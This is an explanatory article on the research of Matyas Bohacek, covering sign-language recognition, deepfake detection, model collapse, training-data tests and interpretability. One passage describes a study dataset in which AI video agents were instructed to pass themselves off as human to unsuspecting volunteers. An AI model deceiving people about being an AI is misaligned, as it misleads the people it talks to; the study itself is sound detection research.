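# Matyas Bohacek: from Czech student researcher to AI work at Stanford

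## Who is Matyas Bohacek, and how did sign language lead him into AI research?

Matyas Bohacek (Matyáš Boháček in Czech, Maty Bohacek on recent papers) is a Czech artificial intelligence (AI) researcher at Stanford University. He published his first research, on software that recognises sign language, while at high school in Prague. His later work is mostly in media forensics, the study of whether images, recordings and videos are authentic and where they came from, and interpretability, the study of what neural networks represent internally and how they reach their outputs. He often co-writes papers on deepfakes with Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley. Deepfakes are images, audio or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen.

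### Career

Bohacek attended the Gymnasium of Johannes Kepler, an academic high school in Prague, and did his sign language research with the Department of Cybernetics at the University of West Bohemia in Pilsen. *One Model is Not Enough* (Hrúz, Gruber and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, lists both institutions as affiliations. The computer science bibliography dblp, on its page *Matyas Bohacek*, lists a 2023 paper he wrote alone on how well large language models do high school assignments and whether anyone can detect their use. Nadace Neuron, a Czech foundation that supports science, says in its profile *Matyáš Boháček* that it made possible his placement in AI research at Berkeley.

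Bohacek appears to have entered Stanford in 2023. Vaughan wrote in *Our brains and ears can no longer discern what's real or fake*, in autumn 2025, that he had graduated from high school "just two years ago". His collaborator Marek Hrúz said in *International Achievements Science*, a University of West Bohemia news item from April 2024, that he "is now studying at Stanford". Bohacek told Radio Prague International, in *Czech AI hope at Stanford*, that his professional reason for the move was that the ecosystem was already there and he wanted to "learn from the people who are shaping the industry".

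His adviser at Stanford is Maneesh Agrawala, a professor of computer science who works on computer graphics and human-computer interaction and directs the Brown Institute for Media Innovation. According to an earlier version of his homepage, Bohacek began a visit to Bill Freeman's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in September 2025. Radio Prague International reported that autumn that he was also working as a researcher for Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, and doing research at Berkeley.

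That September he received a silver commemorative medal from Miloš Vystrčil, the president of the Czech Senate. He was one of twenty laureates that year, according to Radio Prague International's *Senate president awards silver medals to outstanding personalities on St. Wenceslas Day*. He had been an ambassador since 2024 for Neuron Junior, a programme for pupils interested in science. According to Nadace Neuron, he argues for the programme by saying that many students who are very curious about the world never consider becoming scientists, often because they cannot picture what a scientist does.

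Bohacek was still at Stanford in 2026. Agrawala lists him on a page updated that year, under a heading that covers students, postdocs and visitors. In May, Bohacek (2026) set out his views in *A Few Things I Believe In*, on a site that describes him as a researcher at Stanford University and places him in San Francisco. His profile on Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data, shows a new paper from about the same time on how AI companies choose and report their benchmarks (*Maty Bohacek*).

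### A conversation in San Jose

Bohacek wrote his first website at six, an online shop for his grandmother, and later moved on to iPhone apps. At 14 he won a scholarship from Apple to spend a week at its conference in San Jose, California. *Devatenáctiletý student Matyáš Boháček pomocí umělé inteligence vytvořil deepfake moderátora* (Lišková, 2024), a Czech video report, gives his age as 19 in March 2024, which suggests the trip was in 2018 or 2019.

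The conference had labs where visitors could talk to Apple's engineers about whatever they were building. One dealt with accessibility, and there he met a deaf man and asked him how he used his phone and laptop. The man replied that written English was not what he would have chosen. He would have preferred American Sign Language, both for giving instructions and for getting the answers. Bohacek took his card, promised him an app and flew home to Prague. (The story is Bohacek's own, as he told it to Radio Prague International some six or seven years later.)

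The programming Bohacek knew was of little use for this. A conventional program follows rules that a programmer has written, and he could not write rules for signing. Two people who sign "hello" move their hands in roughly the same direction but at different speeds and with different small habits, so a rule strict enough to exclude other signs would also exclude some people who sign "hello" correctly. He therefore taught himself AI, where the usual approach to such problems is to collect examples and train a neural network on them.

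A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and outputs another list, in this case one score for each sign it can recognize. The multipliers, or parameters, start out random. In training, a program feeds in a clip that a person has already labelled with its sign, measures how far the scores are from the right answer, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the examples, the network also scores new clips well if the examples were varied enough.

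Bohacek settled on the transformer, a type of network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the frames of a video, by letting each element draw on information from the others through a calculation called attention. For each frame, a layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the frame's query with the keys of all frames, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. It then uses the result to update the numbers that represent the frame. The frame where a hand comes to rest can therefore carry information about where the hand started, however many frames lie between. A transformer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel and stacks many layers of them.

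### How SPOTER names a sign

In 2022, Boháček and Hrúz published the resulting system, SPOTER, in *Sign Pose-based Transformer for Word-level Sign Language Recognition*. They wanted it to be light enough to run on a phone, which explains most of its design.

Software can process signing as video or as pose landmarks, which are the estimated positions of points on the body, hands and head. A video-based system processes the pixels of every frame, including clothing and background. A pose-based system extracts the landmarks from each frame and discards the picture. According to Hrúz and colleagues, landmarks remove differences in clothing, skin tone and surroundings, so a network needs fewer examples to learn from, but they may also lose the nuances that separate two similar signs.

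SPOTER is pose-based and gets its landmarks from Apple's Vision software, which finds 54 points in each frame: 21 on each hand, five on the head (eyes, ears and nose) and seven elsewhere on the body, including both wrists. Each point has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, so a frame becomes a list of 108 numbers. The coordinates run from 0 at the bottom left of the picture to 1 at the top right. When Vision can't find a point, the system sets both its coordinates to 0.

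During training only, the program then varies the poses at random so that the network does not memorise the particular recordings. It may rotate the whole figure by up to 13 degrees, cut up to 15% of the picture's width from either side and stretch what remains, or tilt the figure in perspective as if the camera stood at an angle. In a fourth variation, specific to signing, the program moves along each arm and gives every joint a 30% chance of turning by up to 4 degrees, which imitates the harmless differences between performances of the same sign. Each variation stays constant throughout a clip.

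Next comes the rescaling, which turned out to matter more than anything else. Raw coordinates depend on where the signer stands and how far away the camera is, and neither has any bearing on the sign. Boháček and Hrúz therefore measure everything against the signer's own body. They take half the distance between the shoulders as one "head unit" and draw a box around the signing space, the region in front of the body that signers use. The box is 6 head units wide, with the nose at its centre. It starts half a unit above the left eye and ends 6 units below it. (They give its height as 7 units, though those two offsets add up to 6.5.)

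Suppose the shoulders are 0.2 apart. The head unit is then 0.1 and the box 0.6 wide. With the nose at 0.5, the box runs from 0.2 to 0.8, and a wrist at 0.65 lies 0.45 from its left edge, which is 0.75 of the way across. The system subtracts 0.5 to centre the scale on zero and records 0.25. Now let the signer step back until every distance from the nose has halved. The shoulders are 0.1 apart, the box is 0.3 wide and runs from 0.35 to 0.65, and the wrist has moved to 0.575. That is again 0.75 of the way across, and again the system records 0.25. In general, for a nose at *n* and shoulders *d* apart, a point at *x* becomes

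(*x* − *n*) / 3*d*

and both a step sideways and a step backwards cancel out. A turn of the body does not. When signers rotate away from the camera their shoulders look closer together in the picture, the box shrinks, and other distances come out too large.

The system gives each hand its own square box, the smallest that fits all its joints with a margin of about a tenth. A fist at the chin therefore has the same hand coordinates as the same fist at the waist. The wrist points still differ in height because the system measures them against the large box.

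The sequence of rescaled poses goes into the transformer. The network adds another 108 numbers to each frame's 108 to mark the frame's place in the sequence. Six layers with nine heads each let the frames exchange information. A second stack of six layers, the decoder, then reduces the whole clip to one answer. Boháček and Hrúz simplified the standard design of this decoder. A translation system's decoder produces a sentence word by word, so its elements attend to one another. SPOTER outputs a single word, so its decoder starts from a single element, the "class query". With only one element, the only attention weight must equal 1, so Boháček and Hrúz removed the comparison from that step to save computation. The class query still attends to the encoded frames and gathers from them what identifies the sign. A last layer turns it into a confidence for every sign in the vocabulary, and the sign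 with the highest confidence is the model's answer.

### What the experiments found

The main test used WLASL, a collection of American Sign Language clips from public teaching material, with many signers and varied backgrounds. Its smallest subset, WLASL100, has 2,038 clips of 100 signs by 97 people. WLASL300 has 5,117 clips of 300 signs. Boháček and Hrúz reported the percentage of test clips for which a system's top prediction was correct.

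| System | Input | WLASL100 | WLASL300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TK-3D ConvNet | video | 77.55 | 68.75 |
| Fusion-3 | video | 75.67 | 68.30 |
| I3D | video | 65.89 | 56.14 |
| SPOTER | pose | 63.18 | 43.78 |
| GCN-BERT | pose | 60.15 | 42.18 |
| Pose-TGCN | pose | 55.43 | 38.32 |

SPOTER scored higher than the other pose-based systems of its day on both subsets, but lower than all the video-based ones. With 100 signs it came close to the baseline, a standard video network called I3D. With 300 signs the gap was more than 12 points, which fits the worry about lost nuances, because a larger vocabulary has more signs that look alike.

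Boháček and Hrúz also tested the system's components separately. Without rescaling or random variation, it scored 44.96% on WLASL100. Rescaling alone raised the score to 58.97%. Adding any one of the four variations raised it by another 1.5 to 2.3 points, all four together brought it to 62.79%, and a little random noise on the coordinates brought it to the final 63.18%. The test set has only 258 clips, so each clip is worth about 0.39 points, and most of these scores differ by whole numbers of clips. The noise therefore gained one clip, and the variations differ from one another by only one or two. The lead over GCN-BERT is about eight clips, or roughly one standard error. Rescaling gained 14 points, or about 36 clips, and is the only design choice in the paper with solid evidence behind it.

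The case for landmarks is stronger when training examples are scarce. Boháček and Hrúz trained SPOTER and I3D on growing portions of LSA64, a set of 3,200 clips of 64 Argentinian signs, after setting a fifth of the clips aside for testing. With a tenth of the training clips, about four per sign, SPOTER reached 88.68% accuracy and I3D 45.47%. With all of them, I3D reached 98.91%. They attribute I3D's slower start to its having to learn from the clips how a human body moves, whereas SPOTER receives body landmarks as input. That is plausible, but the comparison leaves out the data Apple needed to train its landmark finder.

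SPOTER was also smaller and faster than I3D, with 5.92 million parameters to I3D's 12.35 million. Averaged over 100 clips, it needed 1.42 billion arithmetic operations, including the landmark finder, compared with 5.22 billion for I3D, and took 0.05 seconds compared with 0.55. The operation counts are the more reliable comparison, because the elevenfold difference in time comes partly from different machines. Boháček and Hrúz timed both networks on an Nvidia graphics card but ran the landmark finder on an Apple M1 chip, since Apple's software requires Apple's operating system.

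They reported a score of 100% on LSA64 as a whole, over five repetitions. This is probably the least informative result in the paper. Only ten people recorded LSA64, and the clips were split randomly into training and test sets without separating the signers. If all ten recorded every sign equally often, each made each sign five times. Under a random split of four to one, fewer than one test clip in a thousand would then lack a training clip of the same person making the same sign. The perfect score therefore shows that SPOTER can recognise further repetitions by people it has been trained on. The WLASL scores are a better guide to how it would do with a new signer. Earlier systems had also scored between 96% and 99.84% on LSA64, which left little room to distinguish good systems from very good ones.

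### After SPOTER

SPOTER's makers and their colleagues in Pilsen were the first to build on it. Hrúz and colleagues combined it with I3D and a video-based transformer, TimeSformer, expecting systems with different inputs to make different mistakes. They replaced Apple's landmark finder with two others and added nearly 70 facial landmarks. They chose how much weight to give each system's prediction using an evolutionary search, which tests sets of weights and generates new ones from the best. The combination reached 73.84% on WLASL300, a record in July 2022 and 30 percentage points above SPOTER alone. They concluded that video-based methods work better when data and computing power are plentiful, and that landmarks are the better choice otherwise. In 2025, BdSL-SPOTER adapted SPOTER's design to Bengali Sign Language.

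This work does not yet provide what the man in San Jose had asked for. Radio Prague International describes Bohacek's high school project as a translation app that caught the attention of the United Nations, but the published system only labels individual signs. It takes a clip that contains exactly one sign and picks a label from a fixed list, so it mislabels any sign that is not on the list. In real signing, nobody marks where one sign stops and the next begins. Signers also convey meaning with facial expression and posture, and SPOTER's five head points include neither the mouth nor the eyebrows. At 63% accuracy per sign, and if mistakes were independent, a system would get every sign in a five-sign sentence right about one time in ten. Even then, it would only produce labels in the order of the signs, and someone would still have to translate them into English.

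A system that identifies one sign at a time is better suited to a dictionary, because someone looking up an unknown sign has only one to show. In 2023 Bohacek and Saad Hassan presented Sign Spotter, a video-based dictionary of American Sign Language, in a conference paper listed on dblp.

Hrúz then proposed a project to translate video of continuous signing into written text, starting from the pose analysis he had done with Bohacek. In November 2023, both attended a meeting at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore to discuss it. An expert there suggested adding large language models, which already contain much written knowledge about signs and the world. The University of West Bohemia reported that the selection committee ranked the proposal first, and Hrúz was to lead an international team on it at a workshop in the summer of 2024. By then Bohacek had turned to a new subject, working with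 Farid on a deepfake of the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper in one of his first projects at Stanford.

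## How has he worked with Hany Farid on detecting deepfakes?

Bohacek and Farid began working together in 2022, when Bohacek was still at school in Prague. Farid holds posts at Berkeley in computer science and the School of Information. He researches digital forensics, misinformation and human perception, and taught at Dartmouth College for two decades before joining Berkeley, according to The Edge's *Deepfakes with Hany Farid*.

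Boháček and Farid's first work together concerned deepfakes in the war in Ukraine. In mid-March 2022, a video spread online in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. It was a fairly crude deepfake, but hackers briefly got it onto Ukrainian television and the broadcaster's website, as WUSF's *As tech evolves, deepfakes will become even harder to spot* (2022) recounts. Zelenskyy had warned weeks earlier that such a fake would come, which helped people dismiss it. That June, Boháček and Farid's *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022) described software meant to detect more convincing deepfakes. A fuller version, *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November.

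### A model of one man's habits

Researchers usually build a deepfake detector by training a network on many real and fake videos so that it learns the differences. Such detectors often fail on fakes unlike those in their training data, and resizing or re-encoding a video can defeat them. Boháček and Farid cite the Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019–2020, in which 2,116 teams competed for a million dollars. The winning entry classified 65% of unseen videos correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

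They chose to model the person instead. Their program checks whether the speaker moves and talks the way Zelenskyy does, whatever software made the picture. It cuts a video into overlapping ten-second segments and tracks 40 features through each:

- Twenty describe the face. Sixteen are the strengths of particular muscle movements, such as raising the inner brow or dimpling the cheek. The others are head rotation about two axes and the width and height of the mouth.
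- Twelve describe gestures: the horizontal and vertical positions of both shoulders, elbows and wrists. These are pose landmarks, rescaled to a box around the speaker's body as in SPOTER.
- Eight describe the voice, through coefficients that summarise how the sound's energy is distributed across frequencies. The June version had no voice features.

Anyone can raise an eyebrow, so a person can't be identified from the individual values. Instead, the program computes how each pair of features moves together over the ten seconds. This correlation is close to 1 if the two rise and fall together, close to −1 if one rises as the other falls, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Forty features make 780 pairs, so each segment becomes a list of 780 numbers. The most distinctive pair was the right elbow and right shoulder. Zelenskyy tends to gesture with his left arm and let the right one hang, so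 his right elbow follows his shoulder as he shifts from side to side. Another pair reflects a slight asymmetry in his smile.

Boháček and Farid trained the classifier, a one-class support vector machine, only on authentic video. They collected 506 minutes of Zelenskyy in four settings: public addresses, press briefings, a bunker and an armchair. Each segment is a point in a 780-dimensional space, and the algorithm draws a boundary around Zelenskyy's points and classifies anything outside it as an impostor. A wider boundary accepts more genuine segments but can also accept more fakes, so they set it in turn to accept 95%, 99% and 99.9% of genuine segments.

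They tested the model on 57 minutes of video of seven other politicians, including Joe Biden and Angela Merkel, and 63 minutes of video of 250 people from an older research collection. These people stood in for anyone who might impersonate Zelenskyy in a deepfake. They also tested it on three lip-sync deepfakes made for the study, totaling two minutes, and on one minute of the surrender video. The table shows the percentage of segments that the model rejected at the strictest setting.

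| Features | Other politicians | Lip-sync fakes | Surrender video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 90.34 | 12.30 | 75.34 |
| Gestures | 52.21 | 1.04 | 18.33 |
| Voice | 20.92 | 6.66 | 92.96 |
| Face and gestures | 100 | 93.83 | 100 |
| All three | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Lip-sync fakes are the hardest to detect because they alter only the mouth in a real video, leaving Zelenskyy's other movements unchanged. Press reports have given the system's accuracy as both 99.9% and 100%. Both figures probably come from the last row, where the model rejected every fake segment and accepted 99.9% of the real ones.

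That result is weaker than it looks, partly because it rests on only three minutes of real deepfakes. The 506 minutes of genuine footage were also cut into 157,746 overlapping segments, with a new one starting about every fifth of a second. Boháček and Farid split these segments at random into training and test sets, so nearly every genuine test segment shares almost all its footage with one in the training set. The model might well reject more genuine footage from a new speech in a new setting. They warn in the June preprint that mannerisms may not carry over from a formal address to an unscripted interview.

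The method also needs at least eight hours of authentic video and a separate model for each person, which is feasible for a president but not for most victims of deepfakes. Boháček and Farid offered the classifier to reputable news organisations and government agencies but decided not to release it publicly, so that forgers could not use it to refine their fakes. They also thought the method would keep working for some time, because the deepfake software of 2022 produced one or a few frames at a time and could not reproduce habits that play out over ten seconds. Video generators that produce whole clips have since weakened that argument.

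The Cooper project tested how much a forger needs. According to *From Open-Source to Primetime* (2024), the abstract of a talk about the project, a first-year computer science student and his adviser wanted to know whether a photorealistic fake of a news anchor still required a Hollywood studio. They used open-source tools, limited data from the internet and a consumer laptop. After a few weeks, the result was good enough to open a prime-time CNN show. Dickman, Farid and Bohacek discussed the work in *Science* in *Making a digital dupe of Anderson Cooper* (2023). The demonstration used one famous face and did not measure a success rate, but one working example was enough to show that a studio was not required.

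### Telling generated motion from real motion

A model of Zelenskyy does not help detect a video of a stranger that software generated from a text prompt. Bohacek worked on that problem during an internship at Google. For *Human Action CLIPs* (2024), he and Farid first considered fitting 3D models to the bodies in a video and looking for physically implausible movement, but they could not extract the bodies reliably. The paper, which uses a different approach, won a best paper award at a workshop of the AI conference IJCAI in 2025.

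Their method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers by which a neural network represents images, text or video, so that similar items get similar lists. CLIP, a network for images and text, was trained on captioned pictures until each picture's embedding was closer to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. A photograph of a dancer and the words "a person dancing" therefore have similar embeddings. The version of CLIP in this study represents each video frame with 512 numbers. Because such embeddings mainly capture what a picture shows, Bohacek and Farid expected them to survive the compression that destroys pixel-level traces.

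For training and testing, they built DeepAction, a public dataset of 3,100 clips from seven text-to-video models, including Google's Veo and Runway's Gen-3. The clips show 100 everyday actions, such as folding laundry or doing push-ups. They added 100 real stock videos of the same actions so that a classifier could not tell real from fake just by recognising what people were doing. They then used a support vector machine to find the boundary that best separates real frames from generated ones. The program classifies a video as fake if most of its frames fall on the generated side.

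Standard CLIP embeddings with a flat boundary classified 84.3% of frames and 97.0% of whole videos correctly. The video figure is higher because the vote cancels many single-frame errors. A version of CLIP with extra training on part of DeepAction classified 99.2% of videos correctly. The next table shows the standard version's results under harder conditions.

| Test | Videos classified correctly (%) |
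|---|---|
| Generator absent from training (seven trials) | 91.9–96.7 |
| Compressed to a tenth of the original bit rate | 92.3 |
| Half the original resolution | 93.8 |
| A quarter of the original resolution | 72.8 |
| Webcam videos with swapped faces or altered lips | 93.1 |
| Genuine webcam videos | 15.2 |
| Computer-game animation | 39.1 |

The method performs well on generators it wasn't trained on. An earlier method that relied on low-level traces had a far larger drop in performance in a similar test, though on a different dataset and measure. Strong compression has little effect on the new method, but it performs much worse at low resolution, so small details evidently matter too.

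The webcam results are more worrying, because the classifier called about 85% of genuine webcam videos fake. Bohacek and Farid say that everything except the face in such deepfakes is authentic. That would explain why the classifier mistook fakes for real videos, but not why it mistook real videos for fakes. All the real training videos came from one stock library, so the classifier may partly have learned what stock footage looks like and treated anything else as generated. The same doubt applies to another result, in which it flagged 97.1% of 100 generated videos without people in them. That test included no real videos, so a classifier that calls almost everything fake would also score well.

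They also tried a method that compares each frame's embedding with the embeddings of two phrases, such as "real photo" and "fake photo", and picks the closer phrase. They present it as needing no explicit training, and it classified 96.2% of videos correctly. But it worked well only with the retrained CLIP, whose training captions had contained the words "real" and "fake". Standard CLIP scored between 44% and 64%, depending on the phrases.

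### How well detectors cope with newer fakes

The webcam videos came from DeepSpeak, a dataset that Bohacek and Farid made with Sarah Barrington of Berkeley. In August 2024, *DeepSpeak Dataset v1.0* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2024) described the first release, which had 17 hours of real footage from 220 people. The dataset has since grown to over 100 hours, about half of it real, according to *The DeepSpeak Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026). The real half shows 500 people who recorded themselves and consented to the use of their videos. Many earlier datasets lack such consent. To make the fakes convincing, the team used CLIP embeddings to pair people who look alike before swapping their faces.

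Barrington and colleagues tested four published video detectors on DeepSpeak. All four failed, though they did reasonably well on the data they were built for. Retraining helped, but a detector updated for new fakes can lose its ability to catch old ones. After retraining, two versions of a detector called GenConViT rose above 0.9 on DeepSpeak, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but fell below 0.2 on their original test data.

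The dataset's successive versions also let outsiders measure how quickly a detector becomes outdated. For *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025), Richings, Leblanc and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London trained a fairly simple network on version 1.1. It caught 98.7% of the fakes in that version, but only 64.2% of those in version 2.0, which were made with tools they describe as about six months newer. Part of the drop probably comes from avatars, which animate a single photograph. They make up about half the fakes in version 2.0, and version 1.1 has none. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on version 2.0, it caught 99.2% of that version's fakes, so a detector can still catch current fakes if it is trained on current examples.

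Barrington, Bohacek and Farid recorded 200 video calls, totaling 37 hours, between paid volunteers and AI agents for *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026). Each agent combined a language model, a synthetic voice and a moving face from either HeyGen or Tavus. The volunteers did not know beforehand that they would meet an AI, and the agents had instructions to present themselves as human.

Few people said they were fooled. Asked afterwards how long they had taken to realise, 80.5% said under ten seconds and 1% said they never had. But the question gave away the answer, and some people may have remembered realising sooner than they did. The signs they mentioned most often were unnatural movement and tone of voice. The agents also took 3.8 seconds on average to reply, compared with a usual gap of about a quarter of a second in English conversation. Agents with more realistic faces and shorter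 pauses could well fool more people.

Existing detectors did worse. Barrington and colleagues measured each detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where it flags humans as often as it misses agents. Guessing gives 50%. On the HeyGen agents, the best text detector had a rate of 8%, the best audio detector 23% and the best video detector 33%. On the Tavus agents, the same three had rates of 23%, 26% and 72%, so the video detector did worse than guessing. These rates assume a well-chosen threshold, and the audio detector's plain accuracy was only 60% on HeyGen and 49% on Tavus.

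All this evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns people talking to a camera. The tests in *Human Action CLIPs* on scenes generated entirely from text are encouraging, but they used generators from 2024.

### What happens when generators train on their own images

Detection also matters to the companies that build generative image models, which produce images, usually from a text prompt. These models train on pictures from the internet, and more and more of those pictures are AI-generated. In *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, Bohacek and Farid (2023) studied how training on generated images affects a model.

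They used Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding. A second network starts from random noise and removes it gradually, guided by the embedding, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. The model can also start from an existing picture, with a strength setting that controls how much noise is added to it. At 0 the model returns the picture unchanged, and at 1 the picture has effectively no influence on the result.

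The experiment began with 900 photographs of faces, 30 for each of 30 combinations of age, race and gender. Bohacek and Farid used Stable Diffusion to generate a version of each photograph at strength 0.8. They retrained the model's noise-removing network on those 900 generated images, used it to generate 900 more, retrained it on them, and so on for five rounds. In other runs they mixed in real photographs, with as few as one generated image in every 30.

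Every mixture that contained generated images led to collapse by the fifth round. After a slight improvement in the first round, the faces became badly distorted and, in the runs with more generated images, increasingly alike. Training on real photographs alone did not cause this damage. Neither removing the worst images before each round nor matching the colours to real photographs helped. The damage also spread beyond faces. A model retrained with 25% generated images often put the same odd textures into pictures of dog walkers and scuba divers.

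Five more rounds of training on only real photographs partly repaired that model. Its overall realism score returned to the starting level, but some faces stayed distorted. Its score for matching the prompt averaged 27.3, compared with 35.1 originally. Bohacek and Farid call this almost a recovery, which is generous because the gap is nearly three times the original scores' standard deviation of 2.8.

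The main weakness is that they tested only one model, with intensive retraining on a very small set of faces. The study cannot show that one generated image in 30 would ruin a model that a company trains on billions of varied images. Other researchers have found a similar effect. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) summarises work by Alemohammad and colleagues on several models, in which quality or diversity collapsed within a few rounds unless each round included enough fresh data. The amount needed seems to depend on the set-up. *Neon* (2025) uses the degradation to improve image generators, by extrapolating away from the result of self-training.

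### Which images did a model train on?

Artists and photographers also want to know whether companies trained models on their pictures, but companies rarely say. *GenAI Confessions* (Bohacek and Farid, 2025) describes a way to test for this without access to a model's internals. The test uses the fact that when a model starts from a picture it was trained on, its output tends to stay closer to that picture than it would if the picture were new to it.

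The test gives the model the picture and a caption, and has it generate ten images at each of six strengths, from 0.02 to 1. A separate program measures how different each image looks from the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The test keeps the smallest difference at each strength, and logistic regression, a simple statistical model, turns the six numbers into a verdict.

To check it, Bohacek and Farid needed pictures that Stable Diffusion could not have seen. They took photographs of street scenes around San Francisco over two days in July 2024 and arranged them in 100 pairs with similar content, a dataset they call STROLL. They then trained Stable Diffusion briefly on one picture from each pair. At low strengths the two groups looked the same, because the output hardly differs from any starting picture. From 0.4 upwards they separated clearly, even with a caption different from the one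 used in training. The verdict was right 85% of the time. With the threshold set to accuse at most 1% of unused pictures wrongly, the test still identified 74% of the used ones. (Each test set had only about 40 unused pictures, so in practice that limit meant no false accusations at all.)

The same classifier scored 93% on 74 pictures that an older version of Stable Diffusion had memorised from its original training data. The outputs also stayed closer to the originals for ten pictures that Midjourney, a commercial generator, appears to have memorised, but Bohacek and Farid could not classify individual pictures because Midjourney's strength scale is different.

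These tests don't cover the case most likely to reach a court, where the disputed picture is typically one of billions and the model may have been trained on it only a few times. The STROLL photographs made up almost all the data in a short training run, and the other pictures were already known to be memorised. For the memorised sets, the comparison pictures not used in training were AI-generated, which may explain some of the difference. The test also works only on models that accept a starting picture and let the user set how strongly to alter it. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) addresses the harder case. Its test alters the caption as well as the picture, and it draws the images used in training and those not used from the same distribution.

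It would be simpler if datasets came with reliable records. With Ignacio Vilanova Echavarri of Imperial College London, and without Farid, Bohacek proposed a way to grade them. The scheme of Bohacek and Vilanova Echavarri (2025), in *Compliance Rating Scheme*, has six criteria:

1. The makers document how they collected and processed the data.
2. The dataset respects the licence of every item.
3. It flags items whose status is unclear.
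4. Creators can ask for the removal of their work.
5. A log records every change.
6. Each item's metadata names the dataset and how long it will keep the item.

A dataset starts at G and rises one letter for each criterion it meets, up to A. Of four datasets they graded, a collection of generated videos of people got a B and a set of bird photographs got a C. MS COCO, a widely used set of over 300,000 images from the photo site Flickr, got an F, and a set of TikTok dances got a G.

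Every criterion counts equally, so a missing change log counts as heavily as ignoring the licences of thousands of photographers. The accompanying software also reads licences from provenance metadata, a signed record of a file's origin and permitted uses. Bohacek and Vilanova Echavarri acknowledge that most online media still lacks this metadata.

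## What has his interpretability work found inside generative models?

In the collapse study, Bohacek and Farid measured how much whole pictures had deteriorated, but they could not list what was missing from them. In 2025 Bohacek began using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which can produce such a list. He has since used them to study image generators, artistic style and language models.

### Splitting an embedding into concepts

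A single number in an embedding rarely means anything a person could name. A common explanation is that networks represent far more features than they have numbers, so each feature is spread over many numbers and the features overlap. An SAE tries to undo this mixing. It has a dictionary of thousands of items, each as long as the embedding itself, and it rewrites an embedding *x* as a weighted sum of a few of them:

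*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Here the *d*s are the dictionary items, and nearly all the weights *z*, called activations, are zero. The SAE's encoder computes an activation for every item and keeps only the largest few. Its decoder multiplies each item by its activation and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary until the sum comes close to the original embedding.

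The SAE learns its items without concept labels. Ideally each item matches a concept such as "palm tree", and researchers identify that concept by looking at the images where the item is most active.

### What four image generators leave out

People had long noticed that image generators struggle with hands, or with objects in groups of four, but most of the evidence was anecdotal. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for such failures systematically. Bohacek and Thomas Fel of Harvard are equal first authors, and the others are Agrawala and Ekdeep Singh Lubana, also of Harvard. They call a concept a blind spot if a generator produces it much less or much more often than it occurs in comparable real images. The method has five steps:

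1. Take 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a collection of over five billion captioned pictures from the web.
2. Give each caption to the generator, which produces a counterpart to the real image.
3. Run both images through DINOv2, a vision model that learned from pictures without captions. It turns each image into 261 embeddings, most of which describe one small patch.
4. Split each embedding into concepts with an SAE that has a dictionary of 32,000 and keeps the five most active. The team trained it on 1.28 million images from ImageNet, a standard research collection.
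5. For every concept, compare the mean activation in the generated images with the mean in the real ones.

The SAE therefore takes its input from DINOv2, a separate model, and the team treats the generator as a black box that turns text into pictures. This makes it easy to compare generators with different designs, but it can't show where inside a generator a concept gets lost. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2025) instead trained SAEs on the internals of an image generator, SDXL Turbo.

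The comparison in the last step gives each concept a score between 0 and 1. If *g* is its mean activation in generated images and *r* its mean activation in real ones, the score is

1 / (1 + e^−(*g* − *r*))

Equal means give 0.5. A score below 0.1 marks a suppressed concept and one above 0.9 an exaggerated concept. Suppose a concept averages 2.6 in real images and 0.2 in generated ones. The difference is −2.4 and the score 0.083, so the concept counts as suppressed. (The paper also writes the score as a ratio of probabilities, which has the opposite sign under the paper's own definitions. Its examples fit the version given here.)

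Bohacek and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. All four suppressed concepts more often than they exaggerated them. None could reproduce the plain white areas of a document, even when the caption mentioned them. Other gaps were specific to one model. For example, Kandinsky left out pans, which the other three drew. The exaggerated concepts included wood textures, palm trees and the shadows under animals, which came out nearly solid black. The team found no clear case of exaggeration specific to one model.

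The scores of the two Stable Diffusion versions had a correlation of 0.82, but their correlation was only 0.41 with PixArt's scores and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. All four models learned from LAION-5B or data derived from it, so the training data can't explain all the differences between their scores.

A large difference doesn't always mean that the generator failed. Many web captions are product descriptions that leave out most of what the picture shows, so a generated image may lack a bird feeder because the caption never mentioned one. The team therefore tested two suppressed concepts directly. They had ChatGPT write 50 prompts for each, generated five images per prompt and reviewed all of them by hand. Kandinsky sometimes drew a holder or a string but generally failed to produce a bird feeder, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw. The results were reversed for a glossy DVD. This test is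 the best evidence in the paper because it doesn't depend on web captions or the score, but it covers only two of the 32,000 concepts.

The score itself is harder to interpret. It falls below 0.1 only if a concept's mean activation drops by more than about 2.2. Judging by the paper's appendix, activations reach about 10 at most, so the concept would have to appear in more than a fifth of the real images. That is conceivable for plain white areas but not for bird feeders. For its main plots, the team applied a scaling factor of 0.8, which would normally lower the required drop to about 1.8, but this doesn't resolve the problem. The team may have averaged over a narrower set of images than the formula implies.

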